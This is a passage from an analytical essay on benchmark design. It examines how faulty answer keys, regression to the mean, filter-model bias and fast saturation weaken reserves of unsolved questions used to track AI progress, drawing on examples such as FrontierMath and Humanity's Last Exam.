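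Correcting these questions raised GPT-5.2's score on them from 14% to 52%. The other models listed gained 30 to 40 points and ended up between 43% and 50%. Errors in the exam had caused many of the models' apparent failures, but each model still missed about half of the questions after the corrections. A question can be both faulty and hard, so a designer who deletes every faulty question from a reserve instead of repairing it loses headroom.

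Some of the gain may come from how Zhai and colleagues made the repairs. Experts chose the final answers, but models proposed some of the candidates, which could have biased the new key towards answers that models tend to give. All the auditors work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but Qwen's gain was close to the other models' gains.

Reasonable experts could disagree about one of the corrections, which concerns speculative decoding. In this technique, a "draft" model proposes text and a "target" model accepts or rejects it piece by piece. The question was how often the target accepts the draft's proposals if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than always, because the two computations run differently on the hardware and give slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly always, which is correct in theory. An engineer who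 had run the check might still defend the old answer, and the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI say they wanted to include this kind of practical knowledge.

### The corrections to FrontierMath

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) used a similar figure to estimate how many problems were too hard rather than faulty. Across all the runs Epoch AI had collected, models had solved 165 of 290 private problems (57%) at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that unlimited reruns might raise this to 70%. It set aside another 10% for errors, which it considered cautious because it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably beyond the models of the time.

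The first error estimate was far too low. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through the set. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version released in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350 and six times the first estimate.

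With an error rate of 42% instead of 10%, the October calculation cannot support any particular figure. Only 30% of the problems lay beyond the estimated limit for reruns, and errors alone could account for all of them. This doesn't show that the 20% was really zero, because some of the unsolved problems were surely hard as well, and some faulty ones may have been among the 165 that models solved.

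Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, and reports that correcting them raised scores across the board but left the rankings similar. Such faults are easy to overlook because the leaderboard looks sensible even though the headroom is largely false. These findings also suggest that most of the faults were worth fixing, and Epoch AI saved 135 of the 147 problems.

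### How well MADQA's questions held up

Defenders of a reserve can reply that these are failures of checking, and that designers can check unsolved questions before relying on them, as MADQA's designers did. They paid professional annotators for more than 1,200 hours of work, and accepted only those who had made no errors on a trial set of documents. After completing a first version, they reviewed every question that no baseline model or human tester had answered correctly. According to *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, the review led them to replace less than 1% of the questions, mostly because of typos, and to add to the answer key for less than 5%, mostly to allow optional context.

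The designers don't specify whether those percentages refer to the whole set of 2,250 questions. If they do, they are less reassuring than they look. Corrections to 2% of the set would be 45 questions, all from the small group that nobody had answered, and could be a large part of that group. The useful figure for a reserve is the share of unsolved questions that needed correction.

The better evidence is that people who had the right pages scored 99.4%, or about three failures on the 500 test questions. Even if all three were in the Sentinel Pool, people reached an accepted answer to 97 of its 100 questions. By contrast, engineers found flaws in more than half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks they audited.

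The people in this test read only the pages that the annotators had marked as evidence, so they could not notice when another page contradicted the recorded answer. Suppose a question asks for a city's permit revenue in 2018, and another report in the collection gives a revised figure. Someone with only the marked page would give the recorded answer, while a model that found and used the revised figure would be marked wrong. The designers told annotators to write questions with a single answer, but the annotators probably missed at least one conflict in 18,600 pages.

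Even when a question is sound, a score of zero on it can be a grading error. MADQA's string matching marked correct answers wrong, and someone had to read the models' answers to discover this because checking the questions and answer key would not have revealed it.

### What checking costs and where it fails

MADQA's questions are quick to check because the answer is on a page and any careful reader can recognise it. People who had to search for the pages took 3.3 minutes per question on average, so testing all 500 questions would take them about 28 hours. The reserve alone would take five or six hours, or perhaps twice that if its questions are slower to answer.

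Reviewing coding tasks takes much more work. Having six engineers review each of 138 tasks requires 828 reviews, and having five review each of 286 requires 1,430, not counting rechecks. Each reviewer has to understand an unfamiliar project well enough to imagine correct fixes that its tests would reject. The three engineers per task who screened SWE-bench Verified in 2024 were well practiced at this, but they still approved at least 82 flawed tasks, perhaps because they had too few failed attempts to examine. Once a strong model has produced 64 attempts at a task, a reviewer can see which reasonable solutions fail and why.

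Research mathematics is harder still to check. Epoch AI says a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch several hours, and the hardest take days. At one day each, the 338 problems in the corrected version would occupy a mathematician for well over a year, and no single mathematician could judge them all. Testing people on the problems, as MADQA's designers did, wouldn't help much either, because a person's failure on such a problem is very weak evidence that the problem is faulty. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* puts the most informative human score between 30% and 50%, based partly on a competition with too few specialists.

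When few people can judge an answer, auditors often can't decide whether it is right. Zhai and colleagues audited the questions that they did not pass at the first stage. In mathematics and in biology and medicine, they could usually decide whether an answer was right, and more than a third of those answers were wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they left between two-thirds and three-quarters of the answers as uncertain. A designer can't count questions with uncertain answers as headroom, but has no good reason to delete them.

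AI reviewers reduce the cost of review, and for now they seem best at finding possibly faulty questions for people to check. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents found 200 broken tasks and engineers found 249. On FrontierMath, the AI-assisted review flagged about a third of the problems, and the final figure after human review was 42%. An AI reviewer can easily notice that a test calls a function nobody mentioned. It is less able to catch a wrong answer to a question that no model can solve, because it can't work out the right answer itself.

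Proof checkers, such as the one Adamczewski and Bloom use for the Erdős problems, work without an answer key. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the conjecture, and most subjects have no equivalent of a proof checker.

Even after a review that catches most of the faulty questions, much of the reserve can still be faulty. In the last row of the invented example, 100 of the 119 unsolved questions are faulty. A review that catches 80% of them and keeps every sound question leaves 20 faulty questions and 19 sound ones, so about half of the reserve is still false headroom. To bring the faulty share down to about 20%, reviewers would have to catch 95% of the faulty questions without discarding any sound ones.

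### When an unsolved question counts as headroom

The most convincing proof that a question is sound is that someone other than the author has reached the recorded answer without seeing it, using only the information that a model gets. For a document question, that person should search the whole collection. For a coding task, several engineers should write fixes from the description alone, and every working fix should pass the tests. The Pylint task would almost certainly have failed this check. If a problem is so specialised that nobody else can solve it in a reasonable time, a second specialist can at least check the author's solution line by line. This is weaker evidence because a reviewer is more likely to miss a mistake in someone else's argument than to make the same mistake independently.

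The designer should also check how models fail. If several strong models confidently give the same answer and it differs from the key, the designer should recheck the key. If their answers vary, the question is more likely to be hard, though ambiguous wording could produce the same pattern. Zhai and colleagues found that models became more confident, by about 2 to 11 points out of 100, after experts fixed a faulty question's wording, so low confidence may also help identify ambiguity. A person still has to make the final judgement, because models can agree on a wrong answer.

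Designers should repeat this review as models improve, because each sound question that a model solves raises the share of faulty questions among those still unsolved. They should count only confirmed questions as headroom. If they can't confirm every question, a range is more informative than a single number. In February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, so the apparent headroom was 19.1 percentage points. If OpenAI's audit found all the flaws, the headroom on sound tasks could have been as little as 2.7 points.

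## How selecting on failure affects scores and comparisons

Even a reserve with no faulty questions can produce misleading scores. Designers chose its questions because particular models failed them in a particular test. Some of those failures were bad luck, so later scores rise even if models haven't improved. Others came from weaknesses specific to the tested models, which gives every other model an advantage.

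### Scores that rise without progress

A model can fail a question on one attempt and answer it on the next, so whether a question counts as "unsolved" depends on how many attempts were made. Suppose sixteen models each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of one another. The chance that they all fail is

0.9¹⁶ = 0.185

or 18.5%. A reserve of such questions scores 0% on the run that selected it. On the next run the same sixteen models average 10%, although none of them has improved.

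Statisticians call this regression to the mean. MADQA's rule admits more of these questions because it also admits those that one of the sixteen models answered correctly. A question that every model has a 10% chance of answering correctly would get into the Sentinel Pool 51% of the time. If all 100 pool questions were like that, the models would average about 4% on the pool in the run that selected it and 10% in a rerun. This would raise the average score on the 500-question test by about 1.2 points, which is easy to mistake for a slight improvement in the models.

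Humanity's Last Exam shows the effect on a real benchmark. Four of the models that had to fail its questions before submission scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, put this down to randomness in the models' answers, and warn that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress. (The filter also let through multiple-choice questions that one model had answered correctly, which accounts for some of the score.)

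The same thing happens on much harder problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one in the web app and one on Epoch AI's own software. Each run solved six problems, but only four were the same. If Epoch AI had reserved every problem the first run missed, the second run would have solved two of the reserved problems.

Models can also fail questions through bad luck. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared versions of models within the Llama and Qwen families, question by question. Accuracy mostly rose on questions where the first version scored low and fell on those where it scored high. Regression to the mean did not explain all of the changes, since Llama got worse at physics while Qwen improved. On a complete benchmark, lucky and unlucky results roughly cancel out, but a test that over-represents failed questions includes more of the rises than the falls.

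### What sixteen failures can rule out

The formula that bounded a new model's success rate on a whole reserve also works for repeated attempts at one question. After sixteen independent failures, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success is

1 − 0.05^(1/16) = 0.17

or about 17%. Even this modest conclusion needs several qualifications.

If the models differ in ability, 17% is an upper limit only on their average chance of success. The best of the sixteen has failed once, and one failure is compatible with any chance of success up to 95%. The weaker models' failures provide little evidence about what the best one could do on a second attempt.

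The bound also assumes that the question was chosen in advance, whereas a designer screens many questions and keeps those that every model failed. If every model had a 20% chance of answering each of 2,250 questions correctly, the number of questions in MADQA, about 63 would still be unsolved after all sixteen models had tried them, and the 17% bound would be wrong for every one of those.

The most serious problem is that models' failures are not independent. Models learn from similar text and can make the same mistakes. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), 27 runs returned the same wrong value for a problem about effective gravity. Successes overlap too. Epoch AI sorted its FrontierMath runs into six groups, mostly by model, and found that 140 of the 165 problems solved at least once were solved in two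 or more groups.

If sixteen failures carry only as much information as four independent ones, the upper bound rises from 17% to 53%. If all sixteen share one cause, it rises to 95%. That cause may be a gap in the models' knowledge, a search tool that misses a file, or a marking rule that rejects correct answers. Fixing the tool or the rule can make many "unsolved" questions solvable at once, as happened when MADQA's designers replaced their string matching.

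### The bias against the filter models

Now suppose that models A and B each get 800 of 1,000 questions right, and that each would repeat its answers exactly if retested, so luck plays no part. They both fail 120 questions, A alone fails another 80, and B alone fails a different 80. A designer uses A as the filter and reserves the 200 questions it failed. A scores 0% on them by construction, but B scores 40%, because it can answer the 80 that only A failed.

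If the designer adds 300 questions that A answered correctly, to make a test of 500, the expected scores are:

| | 200 questions A failed | 300 questions A answered | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (the filter) | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Model B | 40% | 90% | 70% |

B leads by ten points, although the models are equally good. This is because A's failures make up 40% of the test but only 20% of the original 1,000 questions. Running A again would not reduce the lead, since A fails these questions consistently and not by chance.

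Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected to the practice of building tests from questions that a chosen model, the filter model, fails. They argued that such a test rewards models that are "different without being better". A developer could climb the leaderboard by training on text that the filter model had not seen, so that the new model made different mistakes. They added that any imperfect model would look hopeless on a benchmark made entirely of its own errors. They also objected that filtering stops a test from covering skills the filter model has already mastered, but this applies less to a reserve because the active questions still test those skills.

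In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the bias from selecting on failure using 18 language models. They used AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the questions and removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right. They filtered four datasets with each of the 18 models in turn, then tested all 18 on the remaining questions.

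Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for every model. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would get about 33%. But the ranking changed with the choice of filter. No model rose in the ranking when it served as its own filter, and most fell several places, except for the weakest models, which were already at the bottom.

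Some of the reshuffling was probably noise, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge, because models can easily change rank when their scores all fall within a ten-point range. But noise alone would have moved some models up, so the consistent falls are good evidence of bias. The filtered sets also contained more questions on which human annotators had disagreed.

### A test on models of 2025 and 2026

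Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran a similar test on current models, using 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. The models saw the four answer options but not the question. Ovcharov wanted to remove questions whose correct option a model could recognise just because it sounded like real law. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried each set of options in eight random orders, and Ovcharov discarded the questions it got right at least five times, which left 8,128.

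On the remaining questions, Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% with the question hidden, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested later, scored 49.3%. Most of the other models scored close to what they would get by favouring certain answer positions.

Much of GPT-5.6's lead is real, since it also did better than most models on the discarded questions. But the bias lowered Haiku 4.5's rank. On the kept questions alone, Haiku 4.5 came last of the 13 models in the main test, while weighting each model's results on the kept and discarded questions by their share of the full set puts it roughly third.

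The more often a model chose the same options as the filter, Haiku 4.5, the further its score tended to fall from the discarded questions to the kept ones. The correlation was 0.89 across twelve models, but only 0.58 without one model that picked the first option almost every time. The mechanism should carry over to an ordinary reserve, but the size of these effects may not, because Ovcharov filtered out lucky recognition rather than knowledge.

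The bias is harder to see in the first results from Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not a filter model, scored 13.4%, while o1, which was, scored 8.0%. But o3-mini was tested only on the text questions, and the two models may also have differed in ability. Grok 2, which was not a filter model either, scored 3.0%, lower than most of the filter models.

The models used to filter MADQA's questions included Gemini 3 Pro, the top-scoring AI system on the benchmark. If the question pool is biased as a result, it understates Gemini 3 Pro's ability relative to later models. Questions were still eligible if only one filter model solved them, including those that only Gemini 3 Pro could answer, which reduces any bias.

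### What a score of zero can hide

Two questions with a score of zero can be very different. A model might answer one of them once in 20 attempts and the other never. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a p of 1% has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Its average score over many questions may not show how many it would solve with repeated attempts. A model that averages 1% on 100 questions may have a 1% chance on each, or it may always answer one correctly and never the others. After 100 attempts at each question, it would have solved about 63 in the first case and one in the second. Measuring pass@k directly takes a lot of compute when k is large, so *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for ways to predict it from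 fewer attempts.

Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on 290 FrontierMath problems 32 times. A single run solved about 85 problems, and 134 were solved in at least one run. A designer who had reserved the roughly 205 problems missed in one run would have seen the same model solve about 49 of them in the other 31 runs. Going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5 percentage points to the share of problems solved. Epoch AI also picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none, which puts the upper bound on its chance of solving each problem at about 3% per attempt.

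Some of those ten may have been faulty, given how many FrontierMath problems Epoch AI later corrected. A model may also have a very low chance of solving a problem that is not far out of reach. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that has a 50% chance of getting each step of a ten-step problem right. It solves the problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If a later model gets each step right 90% of the time, it will solve the problem on 35% of attempts.

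*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes measuring small chances of success by sampling answers until one or two are correct and recording the number of attempts. The method suits only questions on which random guessing scores zero, because a model that knows nothing will soon guess the right answer to a question with four options. An evaluator also needs to limit the number of attempts, because the sampling would never end on a question with a wrong answer key.

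The probability that the model assigns to the recorded answer is another signal, and it takes less compute to measure. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and each token has a probability given everything before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.8, the model would produce it about once in 2,500 attempts. If the first probability rises to 0.1 in the next version, that becomes once in 25. Both versions would probably score zero in a single run, even though the answer's probability has risen a hundredfold.

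Measuring the probability a model assigns to the correct answer works best when the answer is short and has one obvious wording. When a correct answer can take many forms, adding up their probabilities is complicated, so *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) counted correct samples instead. If a model reasons before answering, the probability also depends on the particular reasoning it wrote. Evaluators can't use the method if a developer keeps the probabilities private.

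Partial credit is another option where parts of an answer can be marked separately. According to *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, MADQA already collects something similar by comparing the pages and documents a system cites with those that contain the evidence. On the question about Minnesota's permit revenue, a system that found only one of the two necessary reports would still get the total wrong, but its citations would show that it was closer than a system that found neither.

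### A study that predicted later successes

Yang and colleagues tested whether rare correct answers predict what a model can answer after more training. They gave factual questions to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, and told them to answer without reasoning. For each question where a model's most likely answer was wrong, they sampled another 128 answers and counted the correct ones. They then trained the models by rewarding correct answers to other questions, which tested none of the same facts.

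| Correct answers in 128 samples before training | Failed questions answered correctly after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The count was a good predictor of how likely the model was to answer a question correctly after training. That likelihood can differ greatly between two questions that both score zero on the usual single answer, and an evaluator can use the count to tell them apart before training.

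But the models later answered 6% to 13% of the questions for which all 128 samples had been wrong, and sampling could not predict which ones. The study also covers small models before and after one kind of training, which mostly made existing knowledge easier to recall. A new generation of models, with new knowledge and better tools, could solve questions in a much less predictable order.

### Building and reporting a fairer reserve

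The simplest way to correct for bad luck is to rerun the candidate questions before reserving them. A model has to fail 59 independent attempts at a question to bring the upper bound on its chance of solving it down to 5%, and 299 to bring the bound down to 1%. One of MADQA's costlier agents cost $850 to run on 500 questions. At that rate, 59 attempts at each of 100 candidates would cost about $10,000. Ten attempts at each would cost about $1,700 and identify 65% of the questions that the agent has a 10% chance of solving on each attempt. The designer should spend this money on the strongest models available, because failures by weak ones add little evidence that a question is hard.

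The runs used to select questions shouldn't also be used to calculate the baseline score, no matter how many runs there are. *Forty Questions* (2026), which identifies language models from their one-word answers, shows how to separate selection from measurement. It chose the most useful questions using half of each model's answers, measured how well those questions performed on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Only four of the first ten questions chosen were the same for both halves, partly because many questions carried similar information.

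Repeated runs don't remove the bias against filter models. Designers can avoid it by filtering with models that they won't rank, and Phang and colleagues likewise advise against using a filter model to measure how hard the resulting test is. But the strongest models make the best filters and are also the ones people most want to compare. A weaker filter may keep questions that stronger models can already answer. In Ovcharov's results, GPT-5.6 answered half of the questions that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. A reasonable compromise is to filter with the best models from several companies, mark them as filters on the leaderboard, and rank only later models on the reserve.

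Later models from the same companies may inherit some of the disadvantage. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, checks for this kind of problem. It kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer, then compared those families' safety scores with those of three models that were not used to select questions. In this case the bias would favour the five families rather than hurt them, because refusals count as successes.

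Publishing the result of every attempt at every question would let outsiders check for both problems. Evaluators already produce this data but usually discard it after computing the total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* introduces OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 questions. The archive records the exact input and the model's settings, so an analyst can tell a repeated attempt from a changed test.

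Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* page gives a solve rate for each of 1,792 questions. It covers 19 AI systems, but only 39% of the possible results are available, or about seven for a typical question. If all seven are failures, the solve rate is 0%, but the upper bound on the average chance of success is still 35%. Two systems, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, have an overall score of exactly zero, probably because a run broke or covered very few questions. A designer who counted those zeros as ordinary failures would overstate how many systems had tried each question.

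Finally, benchmark operators should report reserve and active scores separately, with a fresh run of an old model for comparison. An invented test with 400 active questions and 100 reserved ones shows why:

| | Active questions | Reserve | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, run used for selection | 80% | 0% | 64.0% |
| Old model, fresh run | 80% | 10% | 66.0% |
| New model | 80% | 14% | 66.8% |

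The last total is 2.8 points higher than the first, but the fresh run shows that 2 of those points were regression to the mean. The separate scores show that the other 0.8 came from four more correct answers in the reserve, and two equally good models could easily differ by that much. Someone who saw only the first and last totals would credit the new model with the whole gain.

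## How long unsolved questions stay unsolved

Even a reserve of sound, fairly scored questions is temporary, because models keep improving. The best evidence of how long one might last comes from benchmarks made almost entirely of questions that models at the time could not answer. When Epoch AI released the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, AI systems had solved three of its problems. By September 2026, they had solved every problem at least once.

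### Humanity's Last Exam

When Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, it was almost entirely a reserve of unsolved questions, because contributors could submit a question only if leading models failed it. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the best early score as 9.1%, by OpenAI's o1. Within weeks, OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web before it answers, scored 26.6%.

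The models of late 2025 did much better. In Stanford AIMS Lab's data, GPT-5 Pro scored 39.5%, Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.7%, and a system that combines several models' answers scored 52.2%. The lab has only 39% of the possible results, so these systems did not all answer the same questions and small gaps between them mean little. Errors in the exam's answer key also lower the scores. If 15.4% of the recorded answers are wrong, in line with the exam makers' estimate of expert disagreement, and no model matches a wrong one, then Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 54% of the questions that have a correct recorded answer.

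By late 2026, Artificial Analysis had moved the exam to its list of legacy evaluations. The exam still ranked models differently from other tests. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI's own comparison tables show Astra last on the exam and nearly perfect on FrontierMath's hardest problems. A rank does not show how much headroom was left, but the exam outlasted some benchmarks that looked much harder.

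### FrontierMath

FrontierMath relies on difficulty and novelty instead of a filter. More than 60 mathematicians helped write previously unpublished problems with answers a program can check. The answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so a model can't score by guessing. The original 300 problems came in three tiers, from very hard undergraduate work to the kind of question a new researcher might explore.

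When Epoch AI released the FrontierMath problems in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might not solve the hardest tier for several years, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. By October 2025, the best single run had reached 29%. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the score at 94% by September 2026. Todd had expected 32% by the end of that year. Epoch AI came closer in October 2025, when it projected 70% in the first half of 2026.

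Some of the rise from 29% to 94% came from models becoming more reliable on problems that at least one of them had already solved. But those problems made up only 57% of the set in October 2025, so they can account for at most 28 of the 65 percentage points. At least 37 points must have come from problems that no model had been credited with solving. Some of those points came from corrections to faulty problems, but in less than a year models had still solved most of the problems that would have been held in reserve.

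Epoch AI added Tier 4 to FrontierMath in July 2025 because models were already making progress on the first three tiers. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, each of which condenses a few weeks of research into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch AI wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades.

| Date | Best model at the time | Score in one run | Problems ever solved |
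|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | not named | about 5% | 3 |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | at least 8 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 17 of 48 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 20 of 48 |
| Mid-2026, corrected set | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | not reported |
| Mid-2026, corrected set | Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | not reported |
| September 2026, corrected set | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | all 43 |

The first row and the last three rows come from 量子位. The others come from Epoch AI's posts, including *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last score to 98% and calls the tier saturated.

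In June 2026, Epoch AI removed 7 of the 50 problems and corrected 12, which makes the last part of this record harder to interpret. Before that, models had failed every run on 28 of 48 problems. Even if all 19 faulty problems were among those 28, at least nine problems that needed no correction went from unsolved to solved in roughly half a year.

Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the last problem to be solved. AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts on his problems, but Astra's solution was close to the one he had in mind.

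### Steady progress and sudden jumps

Much of the apparent leap in Tier 4 scores from 38% to 83% comes from the shape of the scale. In the formula that Ho and colleagues use to link benchmarks, a model's expected score p depends on its capability through ln[p / (1 − p)]. Steady progress therefore raises the score slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If that quantity rises in equal steps of 1.5, for example, the score goes from 5% to 18%, 50%, 82% and 95%.

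On this scale, the rise from 38% to 83% is a gain of 2.1, almost the same as the earlier rise from 5% to 31%. Correcting the problems probably also accounts for some of the later rise. That rise is poor evidence that AI suddenly improved at mathematics in mid-2026, but it shows how fast headroom can disappear once the best models score in the middle of the range.

Other jumps have more specific causes, such as a new tool. Deep Research and ChatGPT Agent could both search the web. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other system in Epoch AI's October 2025 collection had solved, and it was the only system there with web search. By contrast, 32 runs of GPT-5 added just one problem that the others had missed. A designer who picks a reserve by testing models without search may lose much of it once models can search.

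A model may also find a way around the intended difficulty. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one previously unsolved Tier 4 problem, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

Sometimes a jump in scores only reflects a correction to the records. According to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro should have received credit for both, and the older GPT-5 Pro for one, so models could solve that problem earlier than the scores suggested.

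A new model can bring large gains on a benchmark. Epoch AI notes that Claude Mythos scored 80% on GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over very long inputs, when earlier models had all scored below 40%.

### The life of a one-fifth reserve

Suppose a 500-question benchmark has 100 sound questions in reserve, and the best model's score on them follows the Tier 4 record. The reserve provides 19 points of headroom at launch, about 14 points after six months and half a point after fourteen months. If the score instead rose at the pace seen on Humanity's Last Exam, about 11 points would remain after a year, although wrong answer keys might account for several of them.

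This is a rough guide. AI companies have worked hard on mathematics, where a computer can check many answers and developers can reward models for correct ones. Progress on office documents or laboratory work could be slower. But Tier 4 problems took experts weeks to develop, whereas people answer MADQA's questions in a few minutes. Once a designer has removed the grading errors, questions of that kind are unlikely to stay unsolved much longer than research mathematics problems.

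Early results can also make a reserve look more durable than it is. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the number of Tier 4 problems solved at least once rose from 3 to 17. At that rate, the remaining 31 would have lasted until about February 2027. Five months before then, models had solved all of them except the ones Epoch AI removed.

A reserve can't distinguish between models until at least one of them solves some of its questions, so shrinking doesn't mean it has failed. Tier 4 was most useful while the best models solved between a tenth and nine-tenths of it, which lasted most of a year. A wide range of difficulty would keep a reserve useful for longer, as it does for a whole test, but choosing questions because every model fails them doesn't guarantee that range.

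The alternative is to keep adding questions. If 100 questions last fourteen months, replacing them takes about 86 new ones a year. MADQA's annotators spent more than 1,200 hours on 2,250 questions. If only 100 of those had been hard enough to reserve, that would be about 12 hours of work per reserved question, or about 1,000 hours a year for 86. More than 100 may have qualified, so this estimate may be too high at first. But as models improve, annotators will have to write more questions to find one that every model fails.

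### What predicts saturation across 60 benchmarks

FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam attracted unusual attention, so other benchmarks may not follow the same course. Akhtar and colleagues studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks, most of which AI developers regularly use. Their index measures how closely the top five models' scores are bunched. It rated saturation as high or very high for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 rated very high.

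When Akhtar and colleagues analysed many properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Age alone had a modest effect. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The first figure is probably more important for planning a reserve, because it means that more than two in five of the youngest benchmarks had already lost most of their power to separate the best models.

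Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the index depends on the number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 85%. The index is 0.89 if the test has 100 questions and 0.32 if it has 10,000. It is lower for the larger test because larger tests have less random error, which makes a five-point gap better evidence of a real difference. But the finding does not show that models take longer to solve a larger test. It mainly supports reserving enough questions to measure small gains. Twenty reserved questions may last as long as 100 of the same difficulty, but they will give much noisier scores.

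Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in text form, as one that remained unsaturated for years, but Nie and colleagues list its first version among the benchmarks that leading models quickly saturated. The two teams may mean different things by saturation, since a benchmark with high top scores can still have clear gaps between the top five models. Expert curation also tends to go with harder questions and more careful checking, so the lower saturation can't be attributed to any one of these.

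Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable benefit from keeping test data private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy had halved the rate of saturation, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among those four would be about one instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The result does show that secrecy doesn't reliably prevent saturation.

Models can score much lower on fresh questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of finding ways to attack software. According to noze, it scored only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, which a model may have read about in training. Models could similarly exhaust a reserve of well-known problems without becoming more skilled.

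The study did not test reserves. It recommends harder examples and hidden subsets that change over time, which would have a similar purpose, but it did not compare benchmarks with and without these features. Its sample may also favour durable benchmarks. Benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports, and one that models saturated within months might never have appeared in that many.

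### Questions with no answer key

A designer can try to make a reserve last longer by choosing questions that people have not answered either. In August 2025, Nie and colleagues introduced UQ, a set of 500 such questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Most concern mathematics and science, but some involve tasks such as identifying a science-fiction book from part of its plot. One popular question is how large the volume of a polyhedron can be if its edges have a total length of 1.

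Nie and colleagues started with about 3 million unanswered questions on 80 sites and narrowed them down in three stages:

| Stage | Main requirements | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | At least two years old, no answers, enough views and votes | 33,916 |
| Language models | Clear, answerable in principle, objective and difficult | 7,685 |
| Human review | Good quality, not a duplicate, not nearly trivial | 500 |

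In the second stage, one model tried to answer each question and another judged the attempt. A question stayed in only if the judge estimated that the answer had, on average, no more than a 40% chance of being right, and that an expert had no more than a 70% chance of solving the question. This resembles the failure filters of other benchmarks, but nobody knew the right answers, so the judge had to estimate whether the first model had failed.

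An unanswered question isn't always unsolved. Someone may have published the answer elsewhere, or experts may never have noticed the question. The requirements for age, views and votes make these cases less likely but can't rule them out.

UQ's scoring depends on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. To test this, Nie and colleagues took 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which does have an answer key, and had models judge one another's answers without seeing the key. As the models got stronger, their accuracy in judging rose faster than their accuracy in answering.

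UQ's automated checks test whether an answer fits the question and whether it contains factual or logical errors. They can repeat each judgement several times and require the verdicts to agree. Human experts then decide whether the answers that pass are correct.

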